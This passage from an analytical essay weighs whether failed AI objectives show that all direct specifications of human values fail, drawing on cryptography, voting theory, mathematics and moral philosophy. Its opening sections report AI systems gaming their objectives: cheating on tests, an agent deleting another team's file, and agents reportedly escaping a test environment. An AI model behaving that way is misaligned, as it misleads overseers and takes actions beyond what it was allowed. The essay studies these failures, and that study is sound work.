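Critics can also point to failures that really happened. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases in which an AI satisfied its objective as written without doing what its designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people were supposed to reward a robot hand for grasping an object, but the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

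These cases show that the problem is real and takes many forms, but not how common it is, because nobody counted the objectives that worked. Sixty failures would be alarming among a hundred objectives but not among a million. Krakovna and colleagues do mention one success, the surprising "Move 37" that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. They place it on the same spectrum as the overturned block because both were unexpected ways to pursue an objective, though only AlphaGo's objective was correct.

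Larger lists have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 user-reported incidents, with a warning that they are "Reports, not verified events". Its classifier labels only 6 percent of them as reward hacking and rates 41 percent as causing no real damage. The list has no count of the tasks that went well. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out some of the cheating attempts its compilers found, so it isn't a full count of failures.

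Newer tests report rates. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and it includes every result. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios and each model tries every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

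All the models faced the same scenarios, so the flawed wording of the tasks can't explain why some cheated far more often than others. This counts against the idea that any gap in the wording is enough to cause a failure, at least in current systems.

The results also complicate a forecast by Krakovna and colleagues, who expected specification gaming to become a harder problem as AI grew more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models available, yet it cheats the least. The problem could still have become harder, because developers may be putting much more effort into preventing cheating than they did in 2020.

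Measured rates of cheating depend heavily on the method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1 percent of successful attempts. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful ones. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the figures from its review as detections by its current tool, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by planting loopholes whose use a computer can detect.

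The setting also affects how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among those that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 percent cheated.

Kouremetis also tested something like a patch, a strict prompt that listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure. It cut cheating by about three quarters, from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the computers that ran the test, and four models cheated more after a warning. The shift resembles Arbital's story of designers who exclude one bad outcome and get another, except that Arbital's designers make no progress and this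 patch reduced the total amount of cheating.

### What a low rate leaves open

Gray Swan's figures are good evidence about how current models handle tasks like the ones in the test, but weak evidence about a superintelligence, which would have options that no current model has. A model that never exploits a loophole may be honest, or it may not have found it.

A rate that is excellent for ordinary work can also be far too high for an irreversible decision. If an agent cheats in 0.8 percent of runs, and the runs are independent, it has about a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in a hundred runs. A rate doesn't measure severity either, and one serious breach matters more than hundreds of small shortcuts. For example, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) recalls that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing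 AI models.

High rates of cheating on low-stakes tasks may be more informative than low ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that minor cheating is a warning about situations where more is at stake. According to InternetUA, research by Anthropic supports this view, because models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. But a model that is honest about small things won't necessarily be honest about large ones.

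These tests also differ from the argument about "maximize pleasure," which concerns the outcome that scores highest under the objective as written. The tests measure how trained agents behave, and these agents interpret instructions and usually stop when the task is done. A low rate is encouraging for people who want to build that kind of agent, but it doesn't make "maximize pleasure" safer for a machine that maximizes.

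### If the cause is known

Yudkowsky's answer is that he never relied on a sample. His draft chapter included a story about an army neural network that seemed to recognize tanks in a forest but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard protested that he had never suggested using such a network. Yudkowsky replied, "It is a general problem", and said the story was only a vivid illustration of it. The next day, Hibbard (2006) wrote back, "you are not demonstrating a general problem", and said Yudkowsky was only relying on specific examples.

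Yudkowsky's reply is sound in principle, since a known cause would cover untested objectives just as the conservation of energy covers untested perpetual-motion machines.

The evidence for a mechanism that makes every short objective fail has to come from somewhere other than the failed examples. Suppose you are 80 percent confident, on other grounds, that such a mechanism exists, and you think there is a 50 percent chance that every short objective fails even without one. Your probability that they all fail is then 90 percent, and twenty examples that critics chose because they fail don't change it.

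The proposed mechanisms also don't cover every specification. The argument from the complexity of value applies to short specifications, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to objectives that leave something out. To argue that a long specification that includes nearly everything people value would fail, a critic would need another mechanism or a sample of such specifications, and the standard examples don't include any.

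## How cryptography, mechanism design and mathematics read a record of failures

In some other fields with long runs of failures, people eventually learned whether the failures ruled out a whole class of designs. Sometimes the whole class turned out to be hopeless. In other cases, somebody found a working design after decades of trying, and it could closely resemble the ones that had failed. The histories of cryptography, voting theory and mathematics suggest what a critic needs, besides a list of failures, to conclude that untried designs will fail too.

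### The cipher its inventor can't break

Yudkowsky brought cryptography into the debate with MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. The professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs. If 10^100 of them made the program misbehave, someone who tried a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker might find one quickly. In Yudkowsky's view, the attacker's search matters more than the hostility, and a maximizer searches in the same way.

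The dialogue then compares two ways of protecting a file of passwords. An ordinarily cautious programmer encrypts the file, hides the key, and perhaps encrypts the key as well. Each step blocks an attack the programmer has imagined, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A better designer stores only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password but not recover it, so a thief who reads the file gains very little.

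The patches to "make people smile" resemble the hidden keys, since each blocks only one bad outcome. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI use only methods that its operators have approved, so that nobody has to think of every bad method in advance. But security experts responded to stolen password files by finding a better way to write password systems, rather than giving up on writing them.

In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier writes that anyone, amateur or expert, can create a cipher "that he himself can't break". Charles Babbage complained of the same overconfidence in 1864. The hard part, Schneier says, is creating a cipher that nobody else can break, even after years of analysis. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, he recalls a client with no training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day,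 and after the client fixed it, they broke it again in two days.

Designers of objectives have the same trouble. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* describes how the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber thought that an AI built to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and create art. Such an AI could score much higher by building devices that encrypt an endless stream of zeros and later reveal the key. The stream looks random until the key arrives, and then compresses to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to look for options that would score higher than the activities he already admired.

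Schneier's remark means that a designer's own confidence is weak evidence of security, and Bostrom made the same point about objectives that seem safe. It doesn't imply that good ciphers are impossible. Arbital goes further and argues "by induction" that the next AI safety proposal probably won't be a complete solution, since most earlier ones weren't. That is a reasonable prediction about the next proposal, but not about every proposal.

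### Why cryptographers gave up on knapsacks

The knapsack problem is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total. It is hard in general, and Odlyzko notes in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that the fastest known general method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n numbers. In a knapsack cipher, the receiver publishes the list. A sender encrypts a message by adding up the numbers that correspond to the 1s in its binary form, and an eavesdropper who sees the total has to work out which numbers were added.

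The receiver needs a shortcut. Some lists are easy, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, where each number is larger than the sum of all those before it. To find what adds up to 23, you start at the top. 30 is too big, so you take 14, then 7, and then 2. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman proposed disguising such a list by multiplying each number by a secret number and keeping only the remainder after dividing by another. With 17 and 61, the list becomes 34, 51, 58, 55, 22, which has no obvious pattern. The message 10110 then becomes 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. The receiver multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, takes the remainder after dividing by 61, and gets 23. (The real system also shuffles the list.)

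With about 100 numbers, this scheme could run more than 100 times faster than RSA, its main rival, so designers had good reason to keep trying. In 1982, Adi Shamir announced a fast attack on the basic version. The attack only has to find one of the infinitely many pairs of numbers that turn the published list back into an easy one, which need not be the receiver's secret pair. Attacks on other versions soon followed, including one by Ernest Brickell on a version that repeats the disguise several times.

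These failures had a common cause. *A Knapsack-Type Public Key Cryptosystem Based on Arithmetic in Finite Fields*, by Benny Chor and Ronald Rivest, observes that most of the broken systems concealed the same kind of easy list. Odlyzko explains that the multiplication never hid this list completely. Researchers also found two general attacks that solve many knapsacks with very large numbers, whether or not they hide an easy list. An expert therefore had reason to distrust a new knapsack cipher before anyone had attacked it.

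The Chor–Rivest system, which hides its structure differently, was one of the few knapsack systems still unbroken when Odlyzko wrote. Serge Vaudenay broke it with its suggested settings in *Cryptanalysis of the Chor-Rivest cryptosystem* (1998). But Lyubashevsky, Palacio and Segev (2009), in *Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives Provably as Secure as Subset Sum*, describe an encryption method that is as hard to break as randomly chosen knapsack problems are to solve, apart from a modest amount of extra computing. The earlier failures were therefore good evidence against disguising an easy knapsack, but poor evidence against every cipher based on knapsacks.

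### A perfect cipher among the broken ones

Amateurs often reinvent a cipher called Fast XOR, which combines a message with a password repeated over and over. (XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ.) The repetition leaves a pattern that makes the cipher trivial to crack. Arbital quotes Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, on a cipher he invented in college. It added computer-generated, random-looking numbers to the message, and Zimmermann thought no government could break it. Years later, he found the same scheme in textbooks as a simple codebreaking exercise.

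The one-time pad also just adds a key to the message. Its key is truly random and as long as the message, and nobody ever uses it again. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that it is perfectly secret. For any encrypted text and any message of the same length, exactly one key turns one into the other, and all keys are equally likely. Seeing the encrypted text therefore tells an eavesdropper nothing about which message it hides:

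P(message | encrypted text) = P(message).

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an attacker break the one-time pad. Someone who had collected a thousand broken ciphers of the same general form might have expected this one to break too. They would have been wrong, because the broken ciphers all had keys with some pattern or reuse, and the one-time pad's key is random and used only once.

Shannon proved that any perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as messages, so to send a gigabyte with perfect secrecy, people must first share about a gigabyte of secret key. Most people therefore use ciphers without this guarantee. A perfect specification of human values might likewise exist but be too long for anyone to use.

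Shannon's proof also applies only when people follow the rules, such as never reusing a pad. During the Second World War, Soviet officials issued some pads twice, and American codebreakers used the duplicates to read part of the traffic. Arbital describes a subtler gap in a program that checks a password and answers only "Yep" or "Nope". Its builder proves that it can never give any other answer. But the program compares the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker can time the responses and work out each character in turn. The proof is correct but doesn't cover timing. A proof that an objective was safe could fail in the same way if its model of the world left something out.

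### Counting the entries before attacking them

In 2017, NIST accepted 69 designs into the first round of a public competition for encryption and digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. Daniel Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted how many had since been broken. He counts a design as broken if its smallest proposed version turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, the competition's minimum standard.

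| Designs | Number | Broken by 2023 | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Entries still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Entries that NIST chose for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |

Critics of objectives have no comparable failure rate. NIST listed the entries before the attacks, so its count includes the successes as well as the failures. The failure rate was very high for work by specialists, even among the entries that experts selected. Yet cryptographers did not conclude that quantum-resistant encryption was impossible, and in 2024 NIST published standards based on some of the surviving entries.

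The failures also occurred in groups of related schemes. Researchers had studied the approach behind one entry, SIKE, for more than ten years when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in 2022. Their attack took about an hour on an ordinary computer and used extra information that SIKE and closely related schemes had to publish. It did not break more distantly related schemes, which don't publish that information.

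NIST's main standards rely on lattice problems, which involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but people trust them because experts have attacked them for years without much success. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth contains a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time.

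The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break NIST's standards, but expected the attack to improve. Years of failed attacks are evidence that a system resists attackers about as capable as those who tried, but a stronger attacker can find a weakness in a day that the others missed. Likewise, an objective that had survived every human critic could still have a flaw that a more capable critic would find.

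### An impossible goal and a weaker one

Obfuscating a program means scrambling its code so that people can run it but can't understand it. In the strongest version of this goal, someone who has the scrambled code can learn nothing from it beyond what they could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can achieve this for every program.

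"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" constructs programs that reveal a secret when given any program that behaves the same way as input. Someone with a working copy of such a program, however thoroughly scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and read the secret, while someone who can only run the program has no suitable input to give it. The scrambled copy therefore always reveals more than running the program would.

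The same paper defined a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Researchers proposed the first general method in 2013, and attackers then broke many of the early constructions. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built a construction whose security follows from well-studied assumptions.

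The impossibility theorem was about a different goal from that of the broken constructions, so their failures did not confirm it, though an observer in 2017 could easily have thought they did. Similarly, a proof that people can't write an objective whose maximum is the best possible future would not show that they can't write one whose maximum is merely a good future.

### From bad voting rules to impossibility theorems

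Economists who work on mechanism design write rules, such as those for elections or auctions, that are meant to give good results even when participants pursue their own interests. The field began with defects in particular rules. In the 18th century, the Marquis de Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

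Jean-Charles de Borda's rule avoids this by giving points for each place on a ballot, but it has other defects. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. B wins with 7 points to A's 6, although most voters prefer A. If C drops out, A wins, so the result depends on the presence of an option that no voter ranks first. The three supporters of A can also cheat by pretending to rank B last. B then gets only 4 points, and A wins.

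For a long time, people responded to such defects by proposing other rules. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow instead wrote down what a good rule should do:

- It produces a consistent group ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter always gets their way.

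Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this when there are three or more options. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved a similar result about voters who lie about their preferences. Suppose a rule picks a single winner without using chance, lets voters have any preferences, and could elect any of at least three options. Then either one voter always decides the outcome, or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

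These theorems cover voting rules that nobody has invented, so they settled a question that no number of bad rules could have settled. Designers also learned from them what to give up. Suppose people are choosing a temperature for an office, and each has a favorite and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If the favorites are 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the rule picks the middle one, the person who wants 23 gains nothing by asking for 30, since the middle is still 20. Adding payments is another way around the problem. In William Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a person's bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. Nobody can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

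Arrow's theorem applies to part of the argument about AI, because any objective meant to serve everyone has to combine many people's wishes. But coherent extrapolated volition has to combine them too, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer an indirect method. Nor does it apply to methods that compare how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options. Violating one of Arrow's conditions also need not be disastrous, since countries routinely hold elections under voting rules that do so. Philosophers have proved similar theorems about the ethics of population size.

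### Two long searches that ended in November 2026

Linear programming is the task of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums, such as a factory's most profitable mix of products. The possible plans can be pictured as a solid with many flat faces. The simplex method, which dates from 1947, moves along the edges of this solid from corner to corner, using a rule to choose each edge. From 1972, mathematicians constructed problems that made one well-known rule after another take an enormous number of steps. Other methods are reliably fast, but the number of steps they need depends on how many digits the numbers have. For decades, nobody could find a strongly polynomial algorithm, which is an efficient method whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits.

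On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that AI had found, together with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts called these the two big open problems in optimization. The conjecture said that a fairly short path of edges always connects any two corners of a polytope. Because it is false, some walks between corners must be long, whatever rule picks the edges.

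Decades of failed rules therefore did reflect a real impossibility, since no rule for choosing edges can guarantee a short walk from every starting corner. But linear programming still has a strongly polynomial algorithm, so people were right to distrust the next edge-following rule but wrong if they concluded that no such algorithm existed.

Matrix multiplication had a different outcome. The schoolbook method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had brought it down to about 2.37 by 2024. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n^2 entries to write down, and many researchers expected somebody to reach 2 eventually. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) set out independently in *Exposition of OpenAI’s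 Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A paper that followed on November 24 puts the exponent at exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, so the hope of reaching 2 was false. For n = 10,000, n^(9/4) is ten times n^2.

Before October, the failures to get below 2.37 and to reach 2 looked like a single failure. One came from a lack of ideas and the other from a real barrier, but no one could have distinguished them from the record of attempts.

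Researchers had already proved limits on particular methods. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that the approach behind the latest records could never get below 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could never get below 2.3078. In 2022, Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou reached about 2.3719 by changing a step on which the 2.3725 limit depended. The new exponent of 2.25 is lower than both limits, so the new method must fall outside both classes. Both theorems still hold, but they apply only to the methods they describe.

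### When failures count against a whole class

In the cases where failures counted against untried designs, people could identify what the failures had in common and check a new design for it in advance. For example, a cryptographer could check whether a new cipher hid an easy knapsack. This requires a class with clear boundaries, but clear boundaries aren't enough without a shared cause of failure. "Ciphers that add a key to the message" is a clearly defined class, but its broken members failed because of a flaw that the one-time pad doesn't have.

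A proof covers the whole class, so it replaces the list of failures. After Arrow's theorem, for example, nobody needed to find more faults in Borda's rule. But a proof covers only the class and goal it states, and people have repeatedly gotten around such proofs by changing an assumption that had seemed minor.

Some of the failed objectives meet this standard. Those that maximize one measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as smiles, pleasure or reported satisfaction, form a recognizable family, and they all fail because they leave out most of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem comes close to proving that objectives with such omissions fail, under assumptions that designers can examine. It seems right to distrust the next member of this family before anyone has found its flaw, as cryptographers do with disguised knapsacks.

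Conclusion (c), that every direct specification fails, is more like a claim about "every cipher". Direct specifications include long lists of values, rules about actions, objectives for small tasks, and texts that nobody has thought of. The failures on the standard list don't reveal a property that all of these share, apart from having human authors. A critic could define the class as all specifications that a superintelligence would exploit, but then nobody could tell whether a new specification belonged to it without first knowing whether it failed.

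Cryptographers could also drop knapsack ciphers because they had RSA, which was slower but unbroken. Indirect normativity has no comparable record of withstanding attack. A post titled *security mindset* on GreaterWrong, which carries LessWrong discussions, distinguishes a talent for finding flaws from the ability to build a positive argument for a meaningful guarantee. A critic who finds a flaw in every direct specification on the list still hasn't made a positive argument for indirect normativity.

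### Where the comparison breaks down

Cryptographers define a cipher's security precisely. In one common definition, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted copy of one, and guesses which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. When Vaudenay broke the Chor–Rivest system, its designers couldn't object that his standard for security was too strict.

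"A good outcome" has no formal definition, so whoever proposed a failed objective can always call the result a success or reply that they meant something else. Arbital prefers formal proposals for this reason. Its example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Once somebody pointed out that AIXI would take control of the signal away from its programmers, everyone could agree that the equations implied it.

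The lack of a definition of a safe objective makes it harder to show that a proposal fails, and harder still to show that one succeeds. NIST could tell entrants what they had to achieve, but nobody could write equivalent instructions for a competition in safe objectives. There has been no winner for so long partly because there is no way to recognize one.

The standard examples also have no adversary. Arbital concedes that an AI should not be an adversary if everything goes right, but argues that powerful optimization strains a design in much the same way as an adversary would. A critic in the comments accepted that designers should assume their maximizers might maximize really well, but found it much more speculative to assume that any impressive training process may produce a malicious superintelligence. The failed objectives depend only on the first assumption, so the lack of an adversary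 does little to weaken them as evidence.

How far that version applies depends on how widely the machine searches. Arbital points out that a bridge builder has to find one design that stays up, while a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every possible attack. Writing an objective is like the cryptographer's task if the machine can bring about almost anything, and more like the bridge builder's if it has few options. Most bridges that competent engineers design in good faith are pretty good.

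Security experts often limit what a system has to do. Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by MIRI, says that OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, "can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does" because its developers can't check that much code carefully enough. It also warns that nobody can add security to a finished product, since every part an attacker can reach has to be sound. Bostrom's hope for objectives that confine an AI to a small task fits this advice well.

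Cryptographers have learned to distrust complicated ciphers, but their preference for simplicity is harder to apply here. In MIRI's dialogue, a hypothetical amateur applies twenty clever codes in sequence, and an intern at the National Security Agency cracks them all in an afternoon. Arbital adds the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine. Its designers added a reflector, which scrambled each letter several more times. But the reflector also prevented any letter from standing for itself, which helped codebreakers enormously.

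By this standard, a thousand-page specification of human values would look like twenty amateur codes. But if value is complex, a safe specification has to be long. An extra page about friendship or boredom may add exactly what an objective was missing, whereas an extra gear adds nothing a cipher needs. Yudkowsky accepts both the standard and the complexity of value, which are compatible only if the text can stay simple by pointing to human minds for the details, as coherent extrapolated volition does. They conflict for anyone who wants to state the values directly, and the cryptographers' record doesn't settle which should take priority.

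## What moral philosophy's failure to codify ethics shows

Moral philosophers have been trying to write down what matters for more than two thousand years. Most of the standard failed objectives were illustrations, but the philosophers meant their proposals to succeed. Critics have still found cases where each theory gives an answer that most people reject. The argument is that if so many able people have failed for so long, nobody can write human values down.

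Muehlhauser and Helm compare this record with the search for a definition of knowledge. From Plato onward, many philosophers held that knowledge is justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a simple case of the same kind, you glance at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Your belief about the time is true, and you have good reason to trust the clock, but you don't know what time it is.

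Philosophers then added conditions, and critics found new cases, a cycle the philosopher Brian Weatherson called the "analysis of knowledge merry go round". One proposal was that knowledge can't rest on a false assumption, such as that the clock is running. But suppose a driver sees a barn and believes it is one, in a district where all the other apparent barns are painted fronts. The driver hasn't reasoned from anything false, yet many philosophers deny that the driver knows it is a barn.

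Muehlhauser and Helm see a similar cycle of proposals and counterexamples in ethics. A utilitarian who counts only pleasure seems obliged to plug into a pleasure machine. Someone who treats promises as strictly binding may have to drive past a dying crash victim to keep a lunch appointment. They conclude only that philosophers have not yet found a theory that would produce a good world if a machine enforced it everywhere.

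The parallel with knowledge doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. There is no agreed definition of knowledge, but people can usually tell knowledge from a lucky guess. The stopped clock works as a counterexample only because nearly everyone gives the same verdict on it, so there is something for a definition to capture. "Justified true belief" also classifies almost all cases correctly. As Danaher pointed out, philosophers count a theory as refuted if it fails in any possible world, and few designers need to meet that standard.

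### Why there might be no code to find

Some philosophers, called moral particularists, think the theories failed because no correct set of principles exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* lists the long record of failure among their chief motives. They also have arguments that don't depend on that record.

John McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that each virtue requires all the others. Kindness, for example, requires a sense of fairness, because being kind to one person would sometimes violate another's rights. He follows Aristotle in thinking that no set of rules can capture the ability to judge such cases. However subtle the code, its own author would find cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even though they hadn't changed their mind about anything.

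McDowell expects the objection that consistent people must be following some rule, even if they can't state it. He replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil learns to "add 2" and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both the rule the teacher meant and the one the pupil turned out to be following. McDowell concludes that people continue in the same way because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what, not because a rule runs mechanically in their heads. Since even arithmetic depends on this shared background, he thinks it is a prejudice to demand a formula in ethics before accepting that people judge consistently.

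This argument removes one reason to believe that a moral code must exist, but it doesn't show that none does. The rule "add 2" depends on the same background, and a basic calculator can follow it. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever make a similar point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). They write that Kant's followers "could sleep easily" if his supreme moral principle turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic. McDowell's evidence that ethics differs from arithmetic is mostly that moral rules keep running into exceptions, so his case still depends largely on the record of failed attempts to codify ethics.

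John McDowell's account of moral teaching is more worrying for someone writing instructions for a machine. Teachers pass on a moral outlook with a few examples and an "and so on", and they rely on the pupil to catch on. A machine without the background that humans share, told to keep adding 2, might follow 1,000 with 1,004.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that the same fact can be a reason for different things in different situations. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. *Moral Particularism*, Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that moral reasons vary in the same way. That an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favor if you want to protest against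 a law that has no business regulating private life. Wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate, but that is no reason to do it. Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, discusses another of Dancy's examples. You normally have a reason to return a book to the person who lent it to you, but not if you learn that they stole it.

This view, called holism, would rule out one common kind of objective, in which each good thing has a fixed weight and the machine adds up the total. It doesn't rule out formulas in general. Suppose f is 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and o is 1 if the remark is offensive and 0 if it isn't. The formula

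value = f × (1 − 2o)

gives a funny remark +1 if it is inoffensive and −1 if it is offensive. Being funny counts for the remark in one case and against it in the other, yet the rule fits on one line. Critics of Dancy, including Ridge and McKeever, make the same point without the algebra. They note that Kant seems to have been a holist about happiness, which for him counts in favor of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law.

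Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That matters to philosophers, who want principles to explain why acts are right, but a designer could use an accidental formula as long as it gave the right answers.

The two sides agree that a code exists in one sense. Nearly all of them accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so a table could in principle pair every possible situation with the correct verdict. Philosophers don't call such a table a principle because it would be full of irrelevant details and explain nothing. Designers would reject it because it would be too large. If describing a situation took 1,000 yes-or-no facts, the table would need 2^1000 rows, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Particularists who say that ethics has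 no code therefore mean that it has no finite or illuminating one. Richard Holton, for instance, has defended the view that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

### A short list and a judge

W. D. Ross's list of duties, published in 1930, escapes many of the usual counterexamples because Ross did not try to give a rule for the final verdict on what to do. Each duty always counts, but another may outweigh it. A promise to meet someone for lunch still matters when somebody is bleeding by the roadside, but it matters less than saving that person's life.

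Dancy argues that even these duties don't always count. If you promise not to keep your next three promises, it is hard to see why the next promise you make gives you the usual reason to keep it. Ross's defenders can add conditions, so that a promise is a reason to act only if the act isn't immoral, nobody extracted the promise by force, and so on. Dancy concedes that this may eventually produce a very complex statement to which nobody can think of a counterexample. But he objects that the result would no longer be a reason, only a guarantee that it contains one.

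A designer would welcome such a guarantee, but it would be hard to know whether one had been achieved. The only sign would be that critics could think of no more objections, and Bostrom's warning about smarter machines applies to that situation.

Even with a perfect list of duties, a maximizer would need a way to weigh them, and Ross leaves this to judgment. Particularists hold that no finite formula could turn all the reasons in a case into a verdict. The philosopher Selim Berker argues that this claim undermines their position, because it is unclear what it means for a consideration to "count in favor" of an act if no formula governs how considerations combine. That may be a good objection to particularism, but designers would still lack a formula for weighing duties.

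Ridge and McKeever (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend moral principles without relying on any particular list of them. They start from practical wisdom, the ability to judge reliably in the full range of new situations. They argue that nobody could have this ability unless morality had a regular pattern, with finitely many considerations that can be reasons and finitely many conditions that can strengthen or cancel them. They call their position "generalism as a regulative ideal", which means roughly that people should keep trying to spell out the principles.

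A moral code can be far shorter if conditions affect considerations in regular ways. Suppose there are 30 considerations and 20 conditions, each either present or absent. They can combine in 2^50 ways, or about a quadrillion. If each condition always affects a given consideration in the same way, a table of 30 × 20 = 600 entries covers every effect. The code would also need weights and definitions of its terms, but a team could write that much.

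Mark Schroeder objects that people know many things in other fields without principles, and that Ridge and McKeever assume more practical wisdom than anyone needs to have. Uri Leibowitz thinks moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of situations but can fail in utterly new ones. This seems plausible, and it limits the argument's use to designers. The argument supports a code for familiar kinds of situation, but a superintelligence could create situations that nobody has faced. If human judgment has no reliable pattern in those situations, a machine that consults human minds won't find one either, unless reflection would supply it.

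### Learning "wrong" from a few thousand cases

Children hear adults call perhaps a few thousand acts right or wrong, then apply the words to acts nobody has discussed with them, and mostly agree with other people. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argue that this would be impossible if right acts had nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms, because there would be nothing for a child to learn. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

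Their example shows how closely moral judgments follow plain facts. You learn that someone broke a promise and think the act was wrong. Then you learn that it saved a life and decide it was right. Then you learn that many more people died as a result and return to your first opinion.

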